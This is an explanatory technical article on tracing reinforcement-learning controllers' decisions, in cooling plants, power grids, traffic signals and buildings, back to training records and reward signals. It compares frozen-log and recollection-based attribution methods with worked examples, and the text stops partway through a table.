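# Tracing the behavior of reinforcement-learning controllers to training episodes and reward signals

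## How these controllers learn, and what their training leaves behind

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical score it receives after each one, without being told which decision would have been right. The program tries actions, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters so that actions with better consequences become more likely. Researchers have applied the method to systems that need constant adjustment, such as electricity grids, building cooling and traffic lights. A program that has learned to run such a system is called a reinforcement-learning controller.

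When a conventional controller misbehaves, an engineer can read its rules. A learned controller's rule usually lies in the parameters of a neural network, which nobody chose by hand, and reading them explains very little. An investigator can instead try to find which training episodes, stored data or scores pushed the parameters towards the bad decision. Researchers call this general technique data attribution. How well it works depends on where the training data came from and how much of it still exists, both of which vary widely between controllers.

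### One cooling controller, five minutes at a time

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies ran on two commercial chiller plants. A chiller plant uses refrigeration machines (chillers), pumps and cooling towers to cool the water that carries heat out of a large building. A set of hand-written rules called the Sequence of Operations normally determines which equipment runs and how hard.

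Every five minutes, the plant's sensors give new readings of temperatures, water flow rates and which machines are on. These readings form the state, for which the team kept 50 of the 176 available measurements. The controller responds with an action of 12 components, which are either setpoints (target values that simpler controllers then try to reach) or commands that switch equipment on or off. The reward is a single number, here the negative of the energy the plant consumed in those five minutes. State, action, reward and next state together make one record. An episode, which many papers call a "trajectory", is a sequence of records from a start to an end, such as one simulated day. A real plant runs continuously, so someone has to decide where to divide its log into episodes. The policy is the learned rule that maps a state to an action.

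Five minutes of energy use is a poor guide to a good decision. At these sites a chiller could not switch on or off more than once in two hours, so shutting one down committed the plant well beyond the next reading. Learners therefore work with the return, the total reward from a given moment onwards. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, write it as

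$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

where $r$ is the reward and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Luo and colleagues dropped the discount and used average power over a fixed window, partly because facility managers find a window easier to understand. The choice matters to anyone who traces a decision later. The model that made most of their decisions looked only 15 minutes ahead, so nothing that happened after that could count for or against an action.

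A value function predicts the return. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the controller follows its current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. The difference, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is the advantage of the action. Suppose the current policy would use 400 kilowatt-hours over the next hour, and lowering one setpoint first would reduce this to 380. If energy use counts as negative reward, the value of the state is −400, the value of the action is −380, and the advantage is +20. The learning algorithm doesn't have the true values, so it has to estimate the advantage, and an estimate with the wrong sign changes the policy in the wrong direction.

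BCOOLER, the controller at these two sites, chooses actions by comparing candidates rather than using a network that outputs actions directly. At each step, it generates up to 100,000 candidate actions within hand-written limits. An ensemble of neural networks, trained on the plant's records, predicts each candidate's energy use and 24 other quantities that should stay within bounds. BCOOLER discards candidates that look likely to break a bound. It then usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement within the ensemble, but sometimes tries a less certain one to gain information. A separate hand-written rule sets how many chillers run, and the building management system can still alter an action that fails its safety checks. A strange command may therefore come from the training data, a limit, the chiller rule or a safety check, and data attribution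 applies only to the first.

Other building controllers divide the work differently. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) classifies controllers by where learning connects to the existing equipment. Learning can tune a conventional control loop, replace the loop, share the task with a planner that uses a model of the building, or supply setpoints, as in BCOOLER.

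### Who generates the records, and how long they last

In on-policy training the current policy generates all of its own data, and the learner uses the data briefly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used example. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, describe its alternating rounds. The current policy runs for several episodes and fills a rollout buffer with records. Besides state, action and reward, each record in the buffer holds the log of the probability that the policy gave to the action, the estimated value of the state and the advantage estimate. The learner then draws small batches from the buffer and adjusts the policy parameters $\theta$ to increase

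$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(w\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the advantage estimate, and $w$ is the action's probability under the adjusted policy divided by its probability at the start of the round. The update makes actions with a positive estimate more likely and those with a negative estimate less likely. Clipping removes the gain from moving $w$ further than $\epsilon$ from 1, which keeps each round's change small. The learner then discards the buffer and fills another using the new policy, so a PPO run that saves only its final parameters leaves no records for an investigator.

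Off-policy learners keep their records much longer. They write each one into a replay buffer, a large store from which they repeatedly draw training batches, so a record from an early and clumsy version of the policy can still shape a late one. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, study learners of this kind, whose buffer grows by one record with each round of updating, over a run of typically a thousand to a million rounds. The classic update, Q-learning, shows how a record enters the parameters:

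$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $s'$ is the next state. The stored reward $r$ is inside the bracket, so if a faulty sensor corrupted it once, the corrupted value enters the update every time the learner draws that record. Many implementations overwrite the oldest records once the buffer is full, so even here the early history can be gone by the end of a long run.

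In offline training, the learner uses only a fixed dataset that some other policy produced. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the operating history of a chemical plant as a typical case. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) provides management-system logs collected over six years from 11 North American buildings. Each log is a series of observations, actions and rewards, and the actions come from the baseline policy that was running the building at the time. Offline training is the easiest regime to investigate because the whole dataset can be stored indefinitely.

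A controller that learns only from logs cannot try out actions. Luo and colleagues had this problem with their historical logs, which covered less than a year of operation under the Sequence of Operations. Those rules are deterministic, and many of the recorded actions never changed. A model trained on such data can predict energy use quite well from the weather and the load while learning nothing about the effect of a different setpoint.

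Controllers in real buildings tend to mix these regimes. The house controller tested by Mulayim and colleagues began by learning to imitate historical data, then kept adapting to the occupied house. BCOOLER's team retrained its networks every day on the data collected up to that day, and the previous day's policy had generated the newest records. Eventually the team trained only on BCOOLER's own records, although the old rules had produced roughly ten times as many.

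### Simulated grids, simulated streets and a few real buildings

Grid controllers train in simulators, mainly Grid2Op. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a model of a grid's substations, lines, generators and loads that runs in five-minute steps, usually over several days. One day is 288 records. The most studied actions change the wiring inside a substation, where each line, generator or load can connect to either of two internal bars. A substation with ten connected elements has up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, arrangements. Rewiring has no operating cost and can relieve an overloaded line by rerouting power.

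The state includes each line's loading ratio. According to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a value close to one means the line is near its thermal limit and may disconnect if the overload persists. The same paper reports that learned controllers perform well on the Learning to Run a Power Network benchmarks, which are tasks built on realistic power-flow simulation. It treats human operators' need to audit a controller's recommendations as a separate problem for deployment. These are benchmark results, so they are little evidence of how an attribution method would perform on the logs of a working grid.

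Traffic-signal research also depends on simulators. Dai and Li (2026), in *Double deep network-based traffic signal optimization method*, train an off-policy controller for a single intersection in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for the step from simulation to real signals, cites CityFlow, a simulator built for city-sized networks with many learning controllers. Even research described as "real-world" may use a simulator. Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, report 4.9% to 19.9% less delay than actuated signals (which respond to passing vehicles) in a simulator they calibrated with traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida.

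*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies PPO to a simulated copy of a real corridor with seven intersections, using episodes of 30 simulated minutes. The simpler intersections settled within 300 episodes, or 150 hours of simulated traffic. Those with seven or eight signal phases took two to three times as many episodes.

The content of those hours matters as much as their number. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), many studies train and test controllers on the same or very similar traffic demand. If such a controller fails on the night of a football match, the cause may be that its training included no similar traffic, which can't be traced to any existing episode.

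Live deployments on roads are rarer. The best documented one sets speed limits. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that were trained in a simulator and, in March 2024, began running 67 variable speed-limit controllers along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The system made about 35 million decisions in six months. The learned decisions took effect up to 98% of the time, and safety guards overrode the rest. For traffic lights, *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that an AI system was installed at 19 Beijing intersections and that the congestion index fell by about 19% in the area containing 13 of them. The article does not name the learning method, so it is weak evidence for reinforcement learning in particular.

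Building controllers offer the widest choice of training methods. Researchers can train them in a physics simulator such as EnergyPlus, which *BuildingGym* (2025) packages for the purpose, on logs, or in the building itself. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants, so they used logs and training in the plants themselves, which produced only around 300 records a day.

Their trial compared BCOOLER with Trane's rules at a university chiller plant and at a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The two controllers alternated daily at each site for three months. The team excluded data from the two hours after each switch, so that one controller's lingering effects would not count towards the other's result, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rules at the university and 13% less at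 the mixed-use site, and kept within the comfort and safety bounds about as well.

Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so the saving over an average plant could be larger. But the developers measured their own system, changed its software during the trial, and saw smaller savings on hot days with heavy loads. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout, which seems right.

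Newer field trials are few, but they report energy savings. Mulayim and colleagues ran their controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana and estimated that it saved 20.9% of heat-pump energy, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.3%. The house ran cooler than before, and the occupants complained three times. The team found four earlier residential trials, which totalled 43 days of testing. For data centres, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which offline reinforcement learning saved 14% to 21% of energy in a production facility.

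### Removing an example and training again

Data attribution is simplest when the training set is fixed, because an analyst can remove one example, retrain the model from the start in the same way, and compare the two results. Suppose a model predicts a plant's daily energy use from the outdoor temperature, and one of its thirty training days had a stuck thermometer. If the model predicts 500 kilowatt-hours for tomorrow when trained with that day and 470 when trained without it, the bad day added 30 kilowatt-hours to the prediction.

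The quantity under examination, here tomorrow's prediction, is the attribution target. For a controller it could be the probability of one action or the expected return. Hiraoka and colleagues write the leave-one-out influence of a record $e_i$ in a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ as

$$L(\mathcal{B} \setminus \{e_i\}) - L(\mathcal{B})$$

where $L$ measures the performance of the learner trained on the data in brackets. (They spell out the policy and the Q-function separately; the shorthand changes nothing.) If $L$ is the return and the difference is positive, the controller does better without the record. An influence score is any number that estimates an effect of this kind, whether or not anyone retrains to get it.

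Researchers rarely score every record by removing it and retraining, because this takes one complete training run per record. If a run has a million records and a million updates, scoring them all would need $10^{12}$ updates. Hiraoka and colleagues calculated that this would take more than 462 days for one standard benchmark, a simulated humanoid that learns to walk, but they did not run it to check. Controllers that gather their own data present a deeper difficulty, because removing one record may change which records they collect next.

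Two other questions are easy to confuse with this one. The first, temporal credit assignment, is the question of which action within an episode produced the return. If a plant's energy bill jumps at four in the afternoon, the decision responsible may have been a setpoint chosen at noon. The learning algorithm must estimate this, through its value function or advantage estimates, to learn at all. The answer identifies a moment in the plant's operation, but not which training data made the controller tend to choose that setpoint.

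Saliency maps measure how strongly each input affected a trained network's output at the moment of decision. They might show that the controller lowered the setpoint because of the humidity reading, but not how training led the network to weigh humidity so heavily.

Luo and colleagues varied one action at a time in the model's input and watched the predicted energy use, a test closely related to saliency. They found that early versions often ignored the actions altogether, but the test didn't show why. They proposed that the cause lay in the data, because under fixed rules the actions hardly varied, or varied only together with everything else. Choosing the inputs more carefully fixed much of the problem, but the model still missed the effect of the condenser water pumps, which use a lot of power, so the team left out the rule-based records. This was a crude form of removing data and retraining,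 applied to most of the dataset at once. The live trial was too short to run the old and new versions side by side, so how much the removal helped is unknown.

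## What it means to say that an episode caused a behavior

Removing a record and training again gives a single clear answer only if the rest of the data stay the same. Hu and colleagues note that this condition fails when a controller gathers its own data, because each record changes the policy that collects the next ones. Anyone who removes a record must therefore decide what to do with the data the controller collected afterwards.

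In frozen-log removal, we keep the later data exactly as they were and work out what the learner would have become without the record. In removal with recollection, we let the changed learner gather its own later data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) sets out the mathematics of the difference. The paper is theoretical and its worked cases are toy problems, so it shows that the two methods can give different answers but does not measure how much the answers differ for any real controller.

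### A constructed example: two mornings of cooling

In this invented example, a building controller chooses each morning between pre-cooling the building before people arrive and waiting. It keeps one estimate of the reward for each option, starting at 5 for pre-cooling and 4 for waiting. It picks the option with the higher estimate, then replaces that estimate with the reward it receives. Pre-cooling actually earns 2 on half of all days and 5.5 on the other half, an average of 3.75, while waiting always earns 6.

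| Version of events | Day 1 | Day 2 | Final estimates | Final choice and its true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Pre-cools, earns 2 | Waits, earns 6 | Pre-cool 2, wait 6 | Wait, worth 6 |
| Day-1 update dropped, log frozen | No update | Waits, earns 6, as in the log | Pre-cool 5, wait 6 | Wait, worth 6 |
| Day-1 update dropped, data recollected | No update | Pre-cools, earns 5.5 | Pre-cool 5.5, wait 4 | Pre-cool, worth 3.75 |

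If the log is frozen, dropping the day-1 record makes no difference, so its influence is 0. If the later data is collected again without that record, the controller ends up 2.25 worse off. Without the poor result on day 1, the controller would not have tried waiting on day 2, but an investigator who ran only the first calculation would conclude that the result had nothing to do with the controller's good habit of waiting.

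The last row follows one possible future. If pre-cooling had earned 2 on the second day instead, the controller would have switched to waiting and ended on an option worth 6. Rege's version of recollection averages over the possible futures, which here gives (3.75 + 6)/2, or 4.875, so the day-1 record is worth 1.125. The average is usually the better summary because it doesn't depend on which sort of day the analyst draws.

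"Dropping" a record means that the learner does not update from it, though the day still happened and the building still got cooled. Rege gives every record a weight, which is 1 in the original run and 0 if the record is dropped. Changing the weight can't alter anything before the record, because the learner updates from a record only after observing it.

### The three choices behind an attribution

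Rege argues that researchers in this area often use similar words but study different things, and that three separate choices define what each one measures.

To say that an episode caused a behavior, an analyst has to make several choices, none of which determines the others. The first is the unit, which can be a stored record, a whole episode, or one use of a record at one moment of training. Rege prefers the last. The same reward of 2 for pre-cooling would have a quite different effect on day 300, when the controller had other estimates, so identical contents at two times count as two records. The analyst also has to decide whether to freeze later data, collect it again, or collect it again for a while and then freeze it. Some methods use older data instead of collecting it again. Finally, the analyst has to pick the attribution target and decide whether to measure it on the final policy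 or at a checkpoint (a copy of the learner saved partway through training).

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, reached a similar conclusion for fixed datasets, where the choices are which behavior to measure, how to change the example and how to retrain. They tested it on a classifier of clothing images that was simple enough to have a single best solution, so they could compute accurate reference answers instead of relying on quick estimates. Measuring the classifier's behavior differently, or increasing an example's weight instead of removing it, could substantially change how the training examples ranked. Scores calculated for one small update were almost uncorrelated with scores calculated as if the model had settled at a new optimum. Two methods can therefore rank the same records differently without either being wrong, and there is another way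 for this to happen when a learner collects its own data.

The unit can be smaller than a record. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, studied a car that learned to drive in the CARLA simulator by Q-learning, using a table of values instead of a neural network. For each "bad experience", a record of an event such as a collision or leaving the road, they could remove the whole record or delete only the penalty in its reward. The table below compares their work with three other studies. The entries for Hiraoka and colleagues and for Hu and colleagues follow Rege's classification.

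| Work | Unit | Later data | Attribution target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiraoka and colleagues | A record in the replay buffer | Frozen | Final performance |
| Hu and colleagues | A record in a recent rollout buffer | A short window only | An action or the return at a nearby checkpoint |
| Irfan and colleagues | Records of bad events, or only their penalties | Frozen | The preferred action in one state |
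| Rege | One record at one moment of training | Recollected | Any number computed from the final policy |

The right row depends on what the investigator plans to do. Someone who plans to clean a stored dataset and retrain on what is left needs the frozen-log answer, because the remaining data will stay the same. Someone who suspects that a sensor fault in the first week sent all of training in the wrong direction needs the recollection answer.

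### Computing the frozen-log answer

Frozen-log removal seems to be the easier calculation, and it was exact for the simulated car. Irfan and colleagues had logged every update with its step size, and replaying the log from the same starting table reproduced the trained table exactly. They could therefore leave out any record, replay the rest, and compute how the trained table would have changed.

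In one case, the car braked and steered left at a junction instead of accelerating straight on. In the trained table, the value of braking left was 6.14 higher than that of accelerating straight on. In training episode 435, the car had accelerated straight on from the same state and left the road. Without the record of that event, accelerating straight on was ahead by 1.49. With the record but without its penalty, braking left was ahead by 0.48. The penalty therefore accounts for 5.66 of the total swing of 7.63. The other 1.97 came from the rest of the record, including the fact that the episode ended there.

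The team repeated the exercise for 47 decisions, each shortly before the failure of a policy trained without the bad experiences or without their penalties. In 46 cases, removing or neutralizing a small group of records made the trained car choose what the failing policy had chosen. In 25 of the 47, changing a single record was enough to change the car's choice.

These results are about as precise as attribution gets, but they apply only to a frozen log. Irfan and colleagues say that the method does not model how retraining would change the car's exploration or its teacher's interventions. Without the record from episode 435, the car would have rated accelerating straight ahead more highly. It might well have tried that again, left the road again and ended up with much the same table. If so, the frozen log makes that record look more important than it was, the opposite of its effect in the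 pre-cooling example.

A further problem with neural networks is that repeating the same training updates may not reproduce the original run. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved the outputs that a language model had produced during reinforcement learning, then repeated the same updates on them from the same starting model, without removing any. The repeated run should have followed the original, but its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. With a correction for the mismatch between the two runs' models, it kept pace with the original until roughly step 600, then dropped sharply.

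Sheng and colleagues trace the collapse to the baseline, an average success rate that the update subtracts from each reward. When a model trains on its own outputs, the baseline has no effect on average. Once the model differs from the one that generated the data, perhaps only through rounding errors, the baseline can push the two further apart at each step.

Removing a record deliberately creates such a difference, so a large frozen-log effect in a neural-network controller could come partly from this instability. The experiments used language models, so how much the instability affects controllers is an open question. A sensible precaution is to rerun the complete log first and check that it reproduces the original controller.

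### What the frozen log leaves out

Rege's central equation separates the effect of a record into two parts. Define the influence $I$ as the rate at which the attribution target changes as the record's weight increases from 1. A positive influence then means that more weight on the record raises the target. If $h$ is everything that had happened up to and including the record, then

$$I_{\text{recollected}} = \mathbb{E}\left[I_{\text{frozen}} \mid h\right] + \sum_{c} \dot{Q}(c \mid h)\,F(h,c)$$

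Here $c$ is one possible sequence of later data, $F(h,c)$ is the target's value after training on it, and $Q(c \mid h)$ is the probability of that sequence. The dot denotes the rate at which this probability changes with the record's weight. The equation follows from the product rule, because the expected target is a sum of probabilities times values and reweighting the record can change both. The first term holds the probabilities fixed and averages the frozen-log effect over possible futures. The second accounts for changes in which data the learner is likely to collect.

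The correction is zero if later data do not depend on the learner. For example, if an offline learner is trained on years of logs from a rule-based building controller, re-collecting the data does not change the frozen-log answer. The correction is also zero if every possible future ends with an equally good policy.

The effect of removing an episode completely splits into the same two parts, with ordinary differences in place of rates of change. In the pre-cooling example, the first part is 0, so the correction is the whole effect. Without the day-1 update, the controller could not have produced the second day in the log, when it waited and earned 6.

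The example also shows that a rate of change can poorly predict the effect of removing a record. Suppose that giving the record a weight of $w$ changes the pre-cooling estimate from 5 to $5 - 3w$. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.9 raises the estimate from 2 to 2.3, which is still well below 4, so the controller still waits on day 2. Its behavior doesn't change until the weight falls to a third. The influence by Rege's definition is therefore 0 even with recollection, although removing the record lowers the return by 2.25. Controllers that always pick the action with the highest estimate switch suddenly in this way. Rege's formula assumes that probabilities change smoothly, which fits policies that choose at random among actions.

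### How far apart the two answers can be

Calculating an episode's effect with the log frozen can give the wrong sign. Rege proves this for a learner that chooses twice between two arms (options that each give a reward of 1 or 0). The attribution target is the final probability of choosing arm 1. The learner starts with a probability of 1/4 for arm 1, tries it and receives 1, and the update raises the probability to exactly 1/2. If arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, arm 0 almost always does, and the step size in the second round is greater than 1, then putting more weight on the first success lowers the target on average when the log is frozen, but raises it when the learner collects the second round again.

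The reversal happens because the update rule divides each reward by the probability of the arm that the learner chose, so a success on an arm it already favors changes the policy less. On a frozen log, extra weight on the first success makes a later update towards arm 1 smaller and a later update away from it larger. When steps are large enough, these changes outweigh the initial gain from the extra weight.

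With recollection, the extra weight also makes the learner more likely to choose arm 1 in the second round. With a second step size of 2, a success on arm 1 raises the probability of choosing it from 0.5 to 0.98, while a success on arm 0 lowers that probability to 0.02. If arm 0 succeeds 90% of the time, Rege's formulas give an influence of about −0.005 for the frozen log and +0.25 for recollection.

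Steps of that size are extreme, and the disagreement shrinks as they get smaller. For a two-armed learner of this kind, Rege proves that the gap is of order $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The frozen-log effect itself is generally of order $\eta$, so over a fixed number of rounds the frozen log becomes a good approximation. With a constant learning rate and $n$ rounds left after the record, the gap is at most

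$$\frac{L_F\,n^2\eta^2}{16\,c^3}$$

where the probability of each arm must stay above $c$, and $L_F$ limits how sharply the target responds to the final policy.

Because of the $n^2$, the limit is much weaker for long training runs. With $\eta = 0.001$, $c = 0.1$ and $L_F = 1$, it is about 0.006 when 10 rounds remain. When 1,000 remain, it is 62.5, which is useless for a target that is a probability. A developer who halves the learning rate may have to train for twice as many rounds, in which case the limit doesn't improve.

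No equivalent proof exists for neural networks, but *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in later data mattered little across two consecutive rounds of PPO. The paper warns that this may not always hold.

Between freezing all the later data and recollecting all of it, Rege defines a compromise called depth-$L$ truncation. The changed learner gathers its own data for $L$ rounds. After that, each new record follows the probabilities that the original learner would have produced, but the changed learner goes on updating from what it receives. Setting $L$ to 0 gives the average frozen-log effect, and setting it to the number of remaining rounds gives full recollection. The error is exactly the sum of the corrections from the omitted rounds. For a record at round $t$ of a run with $T$ rounds, it is at most

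$$B \sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T} S_s\,\Delta_s \prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1} \rho_u$$

$B$ is an upper bound on how far the record's own update moves the parameters. $S_s$ measures how strongly the data in round $s$ depend on the parameters, and $\Delta_s$ measures how much the expected final result varies with what happens in that round. Each $\rho_u$ is the largest factor by which one later update can multiply an existing difference between the two learners.

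If every $\rho_u$ is 0.9 and the other quantities are constant, 44 rounds of recollection leave out only about 1% of the total for a long run. If the updates amplify differences, making $\rho_u$ greater than 1, the later rounds can matter more than the early ones, and the formula doesn't justify a short window. Rege uses this result to interpret Hu and colleagues' restriction to a recent buffer and a nearby checkpoint as a small value of $L$. This is a reasonable defense of such methods in principle, but checking whether the window is long enough for a particular controller would require estimating these quantities for its network, which Rege doesn't attempt.

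### Why better frozen-log calculations do not help

Rege proves that an investigator can't, in general, recover the missing correction by doing more work on frozen logs. This holds even if the investigator knows the probability of every possible future in the original run and what any change in the record's weight would do along each of those futures.

The proof describes a family of environments that such an investigator could not tell apart. Each environment has two rounds, and the first is always the same. The learner's state is a single number $\theta$, which after the first round equals 0 if the record has its normal weight and $\epsilon$ if the weight is $1 + \epsilon$. In the second round the environment returns 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and 0 otherwise. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. The target's final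 value is the value returned in the second round.

In the original run $\theta$ is 0, so each result has probability 1/2 whatever $\gamma$ is. If the second round is frozen, reweighting the first record has no effect, because the target copies the frozen result. Environments with $\gamma = 4$ and $\gamma = -4$ therefore have identical logs on average and identical frozen-log effects. If the second round is collected again, the influence is $\gamma/4$, which is +1 when $\gamma = 4$ and −1 when $\gamma = -4$. Only data gathered at a nonzero $\theta$ would depend on $\gamma$, and the original run contains none.

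This environment is unusual in that it reacts directly to a number inside the learner, whereas most physical plants react to what the controller does. If $\theta$ affected only the probabilities of the controller's actions, the developer could look up that connection, because the policy defines it. The theorem therefore rules out a general method but leaves room for methods that use the policy.

### Recollection by reweighting the log

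Rege's positive result covers learners that affect future data only through their actions. In each round, the probability of a new record must split into three factors:

$$D_s(x \mid \text{history})\;\pi_\theta(a \mid x)\;P_s(r \mid x, a, \text{history})$$

The environment produces the state $x$, the policy chooses the action $a$, and the environment returns the reward $r$. Only the probability of the action may depend directly on the learner's parameters $\theta$. The states and rewards can depend on past actions, which are part of the history.

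Now take one possible future and compare its probability under the changed learner with its probability under the original one. The environment's factors are the same in both, so they cancel. What remains is a product of policy ratios:

$$\Lambda(c) = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\theta'_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

where $\theta'_s$ are the parameters that the changed learner would have in round $s$ if it trained on the same data. The expected target under recollection is then the average of $\Lambda(c)\,F'(h,c)$ over futures from the original process, with $F'$ the value that the changed learner reaches on each. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

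Suppose that after the first day, the original learner would pre-cool on the second day with probability 0.2 and the changed learner with probability 0.6. The analyst gives a weight of 3 (0.6/0.2) to logs in which the original learner pre-cooled on the second day, and a weight of 0.5 (0.4/0.8) to logs in which it waited. The weighted logs give the mixture that the changed learner would have produced, so the analyst doesn't have to run the building again.

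The method requires the exact update rule, the action probabilities and some way to evaluate the final policy from the same data. It also requires overlap, meaning that any future the changed learner could encounter must have been possible for the original learner. Rege's theorem requires overlap for small changes in weight, but complete removal requires it for the full change in weight.

The greedy controller in the constructed example fails this test. After earning 2 on the first day, it always waits on the second, so the logs contain no second day of pre-cooling. Recollection requires one, and reweighting cannot supply it. Any controller that trains without some randomness in its actions has the same weakness. PPO learners are less prone to it because they sample actions randomly during training and store the probabilities.

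Rege shows that the probabilities of all futures determine the answer, but this result assumes unlimited data. In practice, a single training run supplies only one future for each record. The weights can also become extreme over a long future, because they multiply. If the changed learner were just 1% more likely to take each of the next 1,000 actions in the log, that log would receive a weight of about 21,000. In a grid simulator with five-minute steps, 1,000 actions take less than four days. A few logs like this can dominate an average, and the estimate then depends mostly on whether the analyst happened to have one of them.

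### Which controllers meet the condition

Rege does not discuss grids, buildings or traffic lights, so we have to infer whether they satisfy the action-only condition. Ordinary training in a simulator probably satisfies it, provided the software chooses weather, demand and faults independently of the learner. A controller that overloads a power line changes the states it sees afterwards, but it does so through its actions. The same is true of a controller in a building whose occupants open windows when they get too warm.

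Training curricula are a more doubtful case. A curriculum presents easier scenarios first, and some use tests of the learner to determine when to move on. Irfan and colleagues' car went through six stages, from a straight road to a full circuit with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. It left each stage once its policy could reach the goal from at least 16 of 20 test positions. If the data from those tests are not in the training log, the learner's parameters affect which scenarios come next in a way the log doesn't show. A car trained without one record might have failed the test at the pedestrian stage and spent hundreds more episodes there, and reweighting the recorded actions would not reveal this.

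If the curriculum promotes the learner based on rewards already in the log, the decision is a function of the history, and the condition can still hold. If it uses separate tests, an analyst would need to know the promotion rule and repeat the tests with the changed learner.

People can create the same difficulty. Engineers changed the software of BCOOLER, the chiller-plant controller, during its live trial. If engineers make such a change because of how the plant behaved, they are responding to recorded history. If they make it because they disliked the network's predictions, the later data depend on the parameters through the engineers' judgment, and no one can write a formula for that dependence.

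If a controller was trained in a simulator, the developer can collect the data again more directly by restoring a checkpoint from just before the record, skipping the update and continuing training, then repeating this with different random numbers and averaging the results. This method doesn't require overlap or the action-only condition, as long as any curriculum is rerun too. Each repetition takes a partial training run, so the method suits a handful of suspected records better than a search through a million. For a controller that learned in an occupied building, the developer would need a simulator accurate enough to stand in for that building, and the BCOOLER team didn't have one for its plants.

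## Attributing a decision to whole episodes in a fixed dataset

With a fixed dataset, frozen-log removal and removal with recollection give the same result, so the main obstacle is the number of training runs. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) reduces that number by removing episodes in groups. Deshmukh and colleagues knew of no earlier work that attributed a reinforcement learner's decisions to its training data.

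Ideally, a decision would be attributed to the smallest set of episodes whose absence would change the action in a given state, but finding that set takes far too much computation. Even a toy dataset of 60 episodes has $2^{60}$ possible sets, roughly a billion billion. Removing one episode at a time would take only 60 training runs for that dataset, but it is still impractical when there are thousands of episodes and each run trains a large network.

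Deshmukh and colleagues say they group episodes to reduce computation. Another reason to group them is that the data can be repetitive. If a building's log includes 40 similar hot Tuesdays, deleting one probably won't change the controller, because the other 39 contain much the same information, but deleting all 40 might.

### From a decision to a cluster of episodes

The method begins by turning each episode into a list of numbers. A sequence encoder, a neural network that reads data in order, takes in the episode's observations, actions and rewards and produces one vector for each of them. The average of these vectors is the episode's embedding. For an episode of $T$ steps it is

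$$t = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(e^{o}_k + e^{a}_k + e^{r}_k\right)$$

where the three terms are the encoder's outputs for the observation, action and reward at step $k$. A standard algorithm called X-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters and chooses how many clusters to make.

Next, the analyst retrains the controller once for each cluster, leaving that cluster out of the data and keeping the algorithm, initial weights and settings the same. The analyst also computes a summary of each reduced dataset by adding up its embeddings, dividing by a constant, and rescaling the result into positive numbers that sum to 1.

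To explain the action in a state $s$, the analyst finds the retrained policies $\pi_j$ whose actions differ most from the original policy's action. If several tie, the method selects the cluster whose removal changed the dataset summary least:

$$K = \arg\max_j\, d\big(\pi_{\text{orig}}(s), \pi_j(s)\big), \qquad c = \arg\min_{k \in K}\, W\big(\bar{d}_{\text{orig}}, \bar{d}_k\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between actions, $\bar{d}$ is a dataset summary, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one list of numbers has to be rearranged to match another. The tie-break substitutes for the "smallest set" in the ideal version.

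Suppose a cooling controller learned from two years of logs, divided into 730 daily episodes. At 5 a.m. on a mild Monday, it sets the chilled water to 6 °C when 9 °C would do. Its setpoints are whole degrees, and the analyst has scaled the distances so that the largest is 1.

| Cluster removed | Days | Setpoint after retraining | Distance from full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot working days | 180 | 6 °C | 0.40 |
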